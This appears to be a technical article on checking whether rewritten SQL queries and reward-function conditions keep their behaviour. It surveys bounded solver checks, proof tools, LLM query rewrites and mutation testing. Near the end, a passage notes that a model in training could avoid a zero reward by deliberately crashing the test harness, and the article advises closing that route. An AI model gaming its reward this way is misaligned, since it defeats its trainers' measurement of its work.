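Without a completeness bound, a tool can still search small databases for counterexamples. *VERIEQL* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that does this with an SMT solver. For a bound of N, the tool gives each table N rows with unknown values, and each row has a flag that can mark it as deleted. Because the solver can delete every row, even a bound of 1 covers the empty table. The tool encodes each step of both queries, including three-valued logic, and adds the database's rules about allowed values. If the solver finds no difference, the tool raises the bound and tries again until time runs out.

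In the paper's introductory example, two queries recommend pages that a user's friends like. One uses an inner join, which keeps only matching rows, and the other uses a left join, which also keeps unmatched rows and fills the gaps with NULL. If the user has no friends, the inner join returns nothing, while the left join returns NULL recommendations.

He and colleagues tested the tool on 24,455 pairs, allowing 10 minutes for each. Of these, 23,994 came from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. Each LeetCode pair consisted of a correct reference query and a user's query that had passed the site's tests.

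| Outcome on the LeetCode pairs | Share |
|---|---|
| Counterexample found | 14.9% |
| No difference found up to the bound reached | 62.1% |
| Queries or rules the tool can't handle | about 23% |

For comparison, the researchers used another tool to run queries on 1,000 random databases with 100 rows per table. This exposed a difference in only 0.5% of the LeetCode pairs. Part of the gap arises because the tools could handle different queries and rules, so it doesn't measure only the advantage of small inputs.

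Many of the mistakes involved missing values. He and colleagues reported problems with 17 exercises to LeetCode, which confirmed and fixed 13 of them before the paper appeared. The existing tests commonly lacked a case with NULL. The tool also found a faulty rule in Apache Calcite, a widely used open-source library that rewrites queries to make them faster. The rule changed a query's result when the query applied `SUM` to an empty table.

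The rules about allowed values were essential. With them, the tool reported counterexamples for 3,586 LeetCode query pairs. Running the queries in MySQL confirmed all but two, and those two were also real differences that a MySQL bug had hidden. Without the rules, the tool reported 11,390 counterexamples, but only 2,754 were genuine. Many of the others used databases that the rules forbid.

### Differences that need a thousand rows

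Among the LeetCode pairs with no difference found, 71% reached a bound of 5 within 10 minutes, 28% reached 10, and 3% reached 100. Few pairs reach high bounds because the formulas grow quickly as the bound rises. In *Bound to be Complete*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this growth for a pair of queries with 29 syntax elements in total. An earlier encoding turned the pair into a formula with 2,916 elements at a bound of 1 and 18,001 at a bound of 3.

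The tool SQLUTION uses shorter formulas to calculate how many copies of a row each query returns. It handled all 997 query pairs in a test set, including 271 that weren't equivalent, while an earlier tool, Polygon, supported 716. A faster tool can check larger tables, but it can't prove equivalence for tables of every size without a completeness bound.

*Few Rows Tell Them Apart* warns that people trust these results too much, and reports that a fifth of the pairs "checked" in one VeriEQL suite weren't equivalent. That figure comes from the VeriEQL paper, in which He et al. inspected all 34 checked pairs in a suite of 64 taken from earlier research and found that 7 weren't equivalent. They also inspected 50 checked LeetCode pairs and found that all were equivalent. With no errors in a sample of 50, the error rate for the checked LeetCode pairs could still be as high as about 6%, but it is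 clearly lower than a fifth.

Two of the seven pairs differ only on databases with more than 1,000 rows. In one, both queries are meant to list airlines with more than 1,000 flights on a single day. The first query groups the flights by year, month and day of the month, but the second leaves out the year and month, so it adds together the flights on the 5th of every month. If an airline has 600 flights on 5 January and 600 on 5 February, only the second query lists it. Neither query returns anything on a database with 1,000 flights or fewer, so no database that small can show the difference.

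He and colleagues conclude that the small-scope hypothesis holds for most of their pairs. They say it can fail when a query has a `LIMIT` clause, which keeps only a set number of rows, or compares a `COUNT` with a large constant. A tester can look for both in the code. The version of the reward function that read only the first 1,000 results had the same kind of constant.

One workaround is to replace 1,000 with 1 in both queries and run the bounded check again. The flight queries then give different results on an input of just two flights, one on 5 January and one on 5 February, which suggests how to build the larger counterexample. If the check with the smaller constant finds no difference, that is only weak evidence that the original queries are equivalent. The workaround also doesn't apply to the rounding difference, which doesn't come from a constant.

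### Proofs without a size limit

Other tools try to prove that two queries agree on databases of any size. SQLSolver translates the question into integer arithmetic about the number of copies of each row, and QED uses a different algebraic form. No tool can settle every pair, because SQL equivalence is undecidable in general.

The number of query pairs these tools can prove equivalent depends heavily on the queries. *SQL-RewriteBench* (Long, Gao and colleagues, 2027) tested SQLSolver and VeriEQL on 180 pairs, each made up of a slow query and an improved version. Database experts helped prepare the pairs, and both queries in each pair gave the same results on the stored data.

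| Tool | Reported as equivalent | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| SQLSolver | 14 | 115 unknown, 51 timeouts |
| VeriEQL | 51 | 129 errors on unsupported pairs |

The 51 and the 14 aren't directly comparable. Long and colleagues describe both as proofs, but VeriEQL's guarantee covers only tables up to the size it reached. For the benchmark, they judge a rewrite by its results on the stored data, because requiring a proof would favour the simpler queries that the tools accept.

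SQLSolver did much better in *Logos* (Ke, Li and Li, 2027), solving 64.0% of 389 query pairs. The paper's own system, also called Logos, solved 86.9%. Logos has a language model write either a proof that the queries are equivalent or a counterexample with a proof that they differ, and the proof checker Rocq verifies the result. Its model of SQL includes NULL and run-time errors, so a rewrite that introduces an error on some input doesn't count as equivalent.

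Logos also handles cases where SQL allows several correct answers. Suppose 21 users match a query that ends in `LIMIT 20` and doesn't specify an order. The database may leave out any one of the 21, so two equivalent queries can return different users, and a differential test would report a mismatch. Ke and colleagues instead compare the full sets of answers that SQL allows. On pairs where order matters, Logos solved 73.1%, and the best of the other tools solved 41.3%.

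*SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean to prove that queries are equivalent on tables of any size, including tables with nullable columns. But it treats a query's result as a set and ignores duplicates. By that standard, the two VIP queries are equivalent because they return the same names. This may be acceptable for a list of names, but not if another query counts the rows.

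Gadgil and colleagues defend the choice by pointing out that real tables rarely contain duplicate rows. But in the VIP example, query B returns a name twice even though every customer has a different number, so the lack of duplicate rows isn't a reliable safeguard. SeQLean also represents decimal columns as exact fractions, so it can't detect rounding differences.

SeQLean lets users state facts about their data, such as "total equals quantity times price", and find out which of them a rewrite depends on. In a test of 16 rewrites that depended on such facts, six needed one that the fixed rule languages of other checkers can't express. A fact like this narrows the domain, and the tool lists it as an assumption of the proof so that someone can check whether the real data satisfies it.

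### How often do AI rewrites of SQL change the result?

In the largest study of this question, *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, Narasayya and Chaudhuri at Microsoft had language models rewrite 118 queries from four private databases and 224 from public benchmarks to make them faster. About 32% of the rewrites returned a different result from the original. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* reports that the study covered over 3,100 rewrites of production queries, though that total may include rewrites of the benchmark queries.

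The 32% rate is similar to the 26% that Dristi and Dwyer found for Python, but Narasayya and Chaudhuri's method probably misses more differences. They compared each pair on the database they had, so they couldn't detect a difference that appears only when a table is empty or when a column contains a NULL that the database happens not to have. The true share of rewrites that aren't equivalent could therefore be higher than 32%, but not lower. The study compared GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, so newer models may do better.

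To find out which rewrites were safe, the researchers used the *query optimizer* in Microsoft's SQL Server, which looks for faster ways to run a query. It applies rules that should preserve a query's meaning to generate many equivalent forms of it. If the old and new queries share a form, they are equivalent. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". This method verified 37% of the rewrites, with a median time of about 1.2 seconds. Existing equivalence checkers couldn't verify any of the rewrites on TPC-DS, one of the public benchmarks.

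If the 32% and the 37% are both shares of all rewrites, about 31% remain unsettled. The verified rewrites are only as reliable as the optimizer's rules, and a rule can be wrong on an empty table, as the faulty one in Calcite was. An optimizer with that rule could verify a rewrite that contains the same mistake.

*Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) builds the optimizer check into a tool for database administrators. LITHE, the rewriting system in *Query Rewriting via LLMs* (Dharwada, Devrani and colleagues, 2025), uses the prover QED for queries that QED can handle. For the rest, it compares results on several smaller databases sampled from the original. It labels each rewrite "provable" or "statistical", so an administrator can see which kind of evidence supports it.

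A small sample of the original database may contain no rows that match a query's conditions, so it can test an empty result that the full database never produces. But a sample can't contain NULLs in a column where the original has none, so a tester has to add them by hand wherever the database's rules allow them.

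## What does each method cost, and how should they be combined?

For a condition of a few lines, computing time rarely matters. The time a person spends preparing a check and dealing with its false alarms matters more.

| | Hand-picked boundary values | Running both versions | Property-based tests | SMT solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human effort | Minutes, for example to write the seven tests for the running example | Little if recorded inputs exist, but comparing outcomes needs care | A few lines for standard types, more for a generator that hits exact thresholds | The most, because someone has to encode the code or prepare it for a tool |
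| Computing time | Almost none | Seconds for small functions; DIFUZZI stops after 60 seconds by default | Usually seconds, with 100 inputs by default | Anything from milliseconds to no answer; one small proof took Z3 0.6 seconds at 64 bits and never finished at 256 |
| Meaning of a clean result | Agreement on the listed inputs | Agreement on the inputs tried; 1,000 random ones suggest that under 0.3% of such inputs expose a difference | The same, for inputs the generator can produce | Agreement on every input the encoding covers |
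| Typical misses | Boundaries nobody thought of, such as rounding | Inputs that are rare or missing from the log | Inputs a filter removes, and exact matches between separately drawn values | Exceptions, rounding and null values that the encoding leaves out |
| False alarms | Inputs that no caller sends | Noise and hidden side effects; ChangeGuard flagged 27 of 93 harmless changes | Inputs that no caller sends | Impossible inputs; without the database's rules, only a quarter of VeriEQL's counterexamples were genuine |

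Property-based tests save some time after a failure, because shrinking often turns a long failing list into a short one.

A clean result can also mean that the checker never judged the contents of its inputs. One of the open-source checkers Ray tried, jsonschema, checks whether data has a required structure. It accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it could not parse any of them.

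### Planting mistakes to test the check

*Mutation analysis* measures how well a check detects mistakes by planting small ones in correct code. Each altered copy is a *mutant*, and the share of mutants the check detects is the *mutation score*. *Investigating Mutation-Guided Refactoring Using Large Language Models* (Djajadi, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds two numbers. If someone changes + to −, a test that adds 0 and 0 still passes, but a test that adds 3 and 2 fails.

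For rewritten conditions, the mutants can be faulty rewrites. The six below cover the mistakes most likely to matter on degenerate inputs. `r` is a list of test results, where None means a test never finished.

| Planted rewrite | Before | After | Input that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped guard | `len(r) > 0 and sum(r) >= t * len(r)` | `sum(r) >= t * len(r)` | `[]`: False becomes True |
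| Shifted comparison | `timeouts > limit` | `timeouts >= limit` | 3 timeouts with a limit of 3: False becomes True |
| Zero treated as missing | `x is None` | `not x` | 0 or an empty list: False becomes True |
| "All passed" to "none failed" | `all(r)` | `False not in r` | `[True, None]`: False becomes True |
| Cleared division | `len(r) > 0 and sum(r) / len(r) >= t` | `len(r) > 0 and sum(r) >= t * len(r)` | 55 passes in 100 with t = 0.55: True becomes False |
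| Reversed guard | `len(r) > 0 and sum(r) / len(r) >= t` | `sum(r) / len(r) >= t and len(r) > 0` | `[]`: False becomes a ZeroDivisionError |

The next table shows which methods should detect each one. These entries come from reasoning about how the methods work, not from an experiment. They assume the following:

- The hand-picked values are None, 0, an empty list, and values at and next to each threshold, with t = 0.5.
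- The log comes from tasks with 100 tests each and t = 0.55.
- The property-based tests use standard generators with small whole numbers.
- The solver works with real numbers and has no flag for errors.

| Planted rewrite | Hand-picked values | Replaying a log | Property-based tests | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped guard | Yes, with `[]` | Only if the log has an empty list | Yes, because `[]` comes early | Yes, with n = 0 |
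| Shifted comparison | Yes, at the limit itself | Yes, if any attempt hit the limit exactly | Yes, because small numbers often coincide | Yes, with two equal numbers |
| Zero treated as missing | Yes, with 0 | Only if x was ever 0 or empty | Yes, because 0 is a likely draw | Yes, unless the encoding uses 0 to mean None |
| "All passed" to "none failed" | No, because None replaces the whole list and not one result | Yes, if any attempt had an unfinished test and no failures | No, because the lists contain only True and False | No, if the encoding treats every result as a pass or a failure |
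| Cleared division | No, because t = 0.5 causes no rounding | Yes, if any attempt passed exactly 55 tests | No, because t almost never equals the pass rate | No, because real numbers don't round |
| Reversed guard | Yes, with `[]` | Only if the log has an empty list | Yes, because `[]` comes early | No, because the formulas don't record the error |

Replaying the log finds the two guard mistakes only if the log contains an empty list, but under these assumptions it is the only method that can find the null and rounding mistakes. The log contains cases that a tester may not think of, such as unfinished tests and tasks with exactly 100 tests.

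A tester who added `[True, None]` and the 55-in-100 case to the hand-picked values would detect all six mistakes. Both are worth adding, but the perfect score would be little evidence that the values catch other mistakes, because the tester chose them to fit these six.

### How many boundary mistakes do checks miss?

In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) applied mutation analysis to KernelBench, whose check some developers use as a training reward. They planted 10,303 faults in correct programs for 188 problems. For 7,384 of these, they had a valid input that exposed the fault. KernelBench's check, which uses five random inputs per problem, missed 16.9% of those 7,384 faults. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as + changed to −, but 22.9% of boundary faults, such as a deleted guard.

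Graphics processors process data in blocks of a fixed size, and a guard stops the last block from running past the end of the data. KernelBench's inputs tend to fill the blocks exactly, so deleting the guard doesn't change the results. Testing more random inputs of the same size wouldn't expose the deletion. The standard inputs are also all between 0 and 1, so they can't expose the deletion of a step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

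When Du and colleagues chose inputs to suit the faults, two per problem detected 98.0% of them. The best pairs usually combined an ordinary random input with one aimed at a particular weakness. The ordinary inputs were necessary because 90 faults showed up only on them. When the researchers chose inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, detection fell to 94.8%, which gives some idea of how much the 98.0% figure overstates the detection of new faults.

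A mutation score doesn't count false alarms, so a check that rejected every program would score 100%. Du and colleagues rebuilt a published fuzzing method that uses very large numbers, and their version rejected correct programs 107 times because of ordinary rounding. Anyone who plants faulty rewrites should also plant a few harmless ones and confirm that the check accepts them.

Changes to a comparison are especially hard to detect. *Teralizer* (Glock, Bauer and Pinzger, 2025) studied Java tests, mostly written by an automatic generator. The tests detected 88% to 99% of the mutants that returned a fixed value, such as true or null, but only 27.7% of those that changed a boundary, for example from > to ≥. Turning suitable tests into property-based ones raised detection of boundary changes to 28.9% with ordinary random inputs and to 30.2% with inputs concentrated near the boundaries.

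Other evidence is more favourable to property-based tests. Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, found that in 40 projects the average property-based test detected about 50 times as many mutants as the average unit test, which checks a hand-picked example. Of the mutants that property-based tests detected, 76% were caught within the first 20 inputs. The projects had far more unit tests, though, and in total the unit tests detected 1,365 mutants while the property-based tests detected 467. Both kinds of test caught the same mutant in only about one in seven cases of detected mutants, which is a good reason to use both.

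Studies have disagreed on whether boundary values work better than random inputs. According to *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (2022), an early study by Hamlet and Taylor favoured random testing, but Reid later found boundary-value analysis better at finding faults in a real software project.

### When no input can reveal a planted fault

Some mutants survive because they behave exactly like the original. The function in Glock and colleagues' introductory example returns x if x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. Changing ≥ to > makes it return −0 for an input of 0, which for whole numbers is still 0. No test can detect this change, so it shouldn't count against the tests.

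These *equivalent mutants* make up 4% to 39% of all mutants in real projects, according to studies cited in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026). No algorithm can identify all of them. Changing `len(r) > 0` to `len(r) >= 1` in the conditions above creates one, because lengths are whole numbers. Even the cleared division is harmless if every task uses t = 0.5.

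Du and colleagues avoid the problem by counting a mutant only if they have a *kill witness*, a valid input on which it fails. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing generators of random inputs, instead uses mutants hand-picked so that each one breaks the property under test. Each of the six planted rewrites has a witness, but a tester should still confirm that the witness is in the domain.

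A test can also miss a fault on every input if it takes its expected answer from the faulty code. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this in an air traffic simulator. One test checked the width of the oval that an aircraft flies while waiting to land. A planted fault made the oval 24% too narrow, far outside the test's 6% tolerance. But the test calculated the expected width with the same faulty code, so it passed.

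After Canedo replaced that calculation with values from published flight procedures, the tests detected 8 more of the 46 mutants. The results come from one simulator, whose author also wrote the tests.

A comparison can also miss a change when two versions of a reward function share a helper. If both call a function that counts passes, and the rewrite changes that function, the old version changes too and the comparison shows no difference. The tester should therefore keep a frozen copy of the old version with everything it calls.

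### A working order

The cheapest checks should come first, because they often settle the matter:

1. **Run both versions on a fixed list of degenerate inputs.** For a reward function, this should include None, an empty list, a list with None inside it, NaN, a threshold of 0, and a pass rate exactly on the threshold, with the list lengths and thresholds that training will use.
2. **Run both versions on many inputs.** Replay recorded inputs, then add a property-based test with one generator for short lists and one for exact thresholds.
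3. **Give the small arithmetic or Boolean core to a solver.** Leave out file handling, logging and anything else that doesn't affect the condition.

It's best to resolve each difference before moving on, because a failure on the empty list can hide the others. It's also worth running the planted rewrites through each step once before trusting a result that shows no differences.

The solver is often unnecessary. If the fixed list reveals an unwanted difference, the simplest response may be to keep the old version. The rewrite in the running example saves only one division per program scored, which is negligible compared with the time spent running the program's tests. A short-lived script with one caller may need only the fixed list. If the possible inputs are few enough to try them all, a proof adds nothing. For example, 5,151 comparisons cover every list of up to 100 results at one threshold.

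A proof is more likely to be worth the effort when there are too many inputs to try and the condition will stay in use for a long time. The effort is also easier to justify when a model produces many rewrites of the same function, since the programmer has to encode the old version only once. A proof is more useful for a reward function than for most code, because training can make an input common even if random tests almost never produced it.

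Changing the code can make the proof easier. Suppose the threshold is always a whole percentage p. The programmer can keep the guard and replace the division with whole-number arithmetic:

```python
def reward(results, p):
    if not results:
        return 0.0
    return 1.0 if 100 * sum(results) >= p * len(results) else 0.0
```

Python's whole numbers are exact and have no size limit, so a solver's proof about whole numbers also holds for this comparison when the code runs. With t = p/100, this version agrees with the original on every list of realistic length, because Python rounds the pass rate and p/100 to the same stored number if they are equal, and any unequal values are too far apart to round together. This version therefore safely removes the division, and it returns 1.0 for 55 passes in 100 with p = 55.

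### Tools that combine methods

To have CrossHair choose the inputs for an existing Hypothesis test, the tester installs the *hypothesis-crosshair* package and adds the setting `backend="crosshair"`. The package's PyPI page gives the example of a test that fails only when an integer equals 123456789. Random inputs would almost never include that number, but a solver can work it out from the comparison. The page also has instructions for running all of a project's Hypothesis tests this way.

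A programmer who uses CrossHair should still keep the fixed list of degenerate inputs, because CrossHair itself has had bugs. Its package entry lists its status as "Pre-Alpha", and its *Changelog* records several errors. CrossHair used to calculate 0 to the power 0 as 0, where Python gives 1. It also treated 0 and −0.0 as different, which produced a false counterexample in a Hypothesis test. Another bug made it "silently" confirm statements about arrays even though counterexamples existed.

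The developers have fixed these bugs, but similar ones may remain. CrossHair also represents some decimal numbers as exact real numbers, so it may miss the rounding difference in the running example.

Teralizer, a tool by Glock and colleagues, combines unit tests, symbolic execution and property-based tests. Given a test that the absolute value of 0 is 0, it follows the path that this input takes through the code, finds that every x ≥ 0 takes the same path and returns x, and writes a property-based test for all such inputs. This worked on small numeric functions, but only 1.7% of 632 real Java projects completed the whole process. Many failed because the symbolic execution couldn't handle their data types.

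### Deciding what a difference means

When a check finds a difference, someone has to decide whether the old behaviour was intended, a bug, or something nobody had decided.

In *Regression Testing with a Natural Language Oracle*, Pradel (2025) labelled by hand 164 differences between versions of four Python libraries. Of these, 139 were intended and 25 weren't. That ratio doesn't apply to rewrites, because many of those changes were bug fixes or new features. A rewrite isn't supposed to change behaviour, so the old behaviour should stand unless there's a reason to reject it.

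Pradel's tool, Testora, found 19 changes that introduced bugs and 11 that fixed a bug by accident. At least nine of these 30 changes involved a missing value, NaN, infinity, an empty matrix or a single sample. In Keras, a faster version of a function treated NaN as a large probability and returned wrong answers. In pandas, a change meant to improve speed also fixed a crash on data containing None.

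Testora has a language model read the description of the change and answer five questions about each difference:

- Is it more than a small change in wording or formatting?
- Does it occur every time, and not just by chance?
- Does the test use only functions meant for outside callers?
- Is the input one that the documentation allows?
- Does the difference match what the developer intended?

Testora reports a difference as unintended only if the answers are yes to the first four questions and no to the last. These are good questions for a person to ask too, and the one about allowed inputs is about the domain. With GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, 58% of the differences that Testora called unintended were unintended, and it recognised 60% of all the unintended ones. That is accurate enough to help choose which differences to look at first, but not to decide whether a difference was intended.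 On average, checking a change took 12.3 minutes and cost $0.003 in model fees.

Newer tools can find more differences, which leaves more to sort through. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) used a language model to write tests aimed at the changed code and found differences in 78.2% of 463 changes. The tool also reports when both versions raise exceptions of different types, which Testora ignores.

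The three differences in the running example need separate decisions. The old function has an explicit guard for the empty list, so the 0.0 was almost certainly intended and the rewrite is wrong. The rewrite is also wrong at 55 passes in 100, because the rule was "at least 55%". But when the threshold came from `1 - 2/3` and one test in three passed, the old function withheld a reward that the programmer meant to give, a bug that the rewrite fixed by accident.

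Probably nobody decided what should happen with None. If only an infrastructure fault can produce None, raising an exception is reasonable. But if the model's program can crash the harness, and training drops attempts that raise an exception, the model could avoid a zero on a hard task by causing a crash, so returning 0.0 is safer.

Each decision should become a test, with the reason beside it. For the original reward function, and assuming the model can crash the harness, the tests could be:

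```python
def test_decided_cases():
    # No results, so no reward.
    assert old([], 0.5) == 0.0
    # A pass rate exactly on the threshold counts.
    assert old([True] * 55 + [False] * 45, 0.55) == 1.0
    # The model can crash the harness, so a crash earns nothing.
    assert old(None, 0.5) == 0.0
```

The expected rewards are hard-coded numbers, so they can't change along with the code. Someone who replaces the function can run the same tests on the new version and delete the old function.
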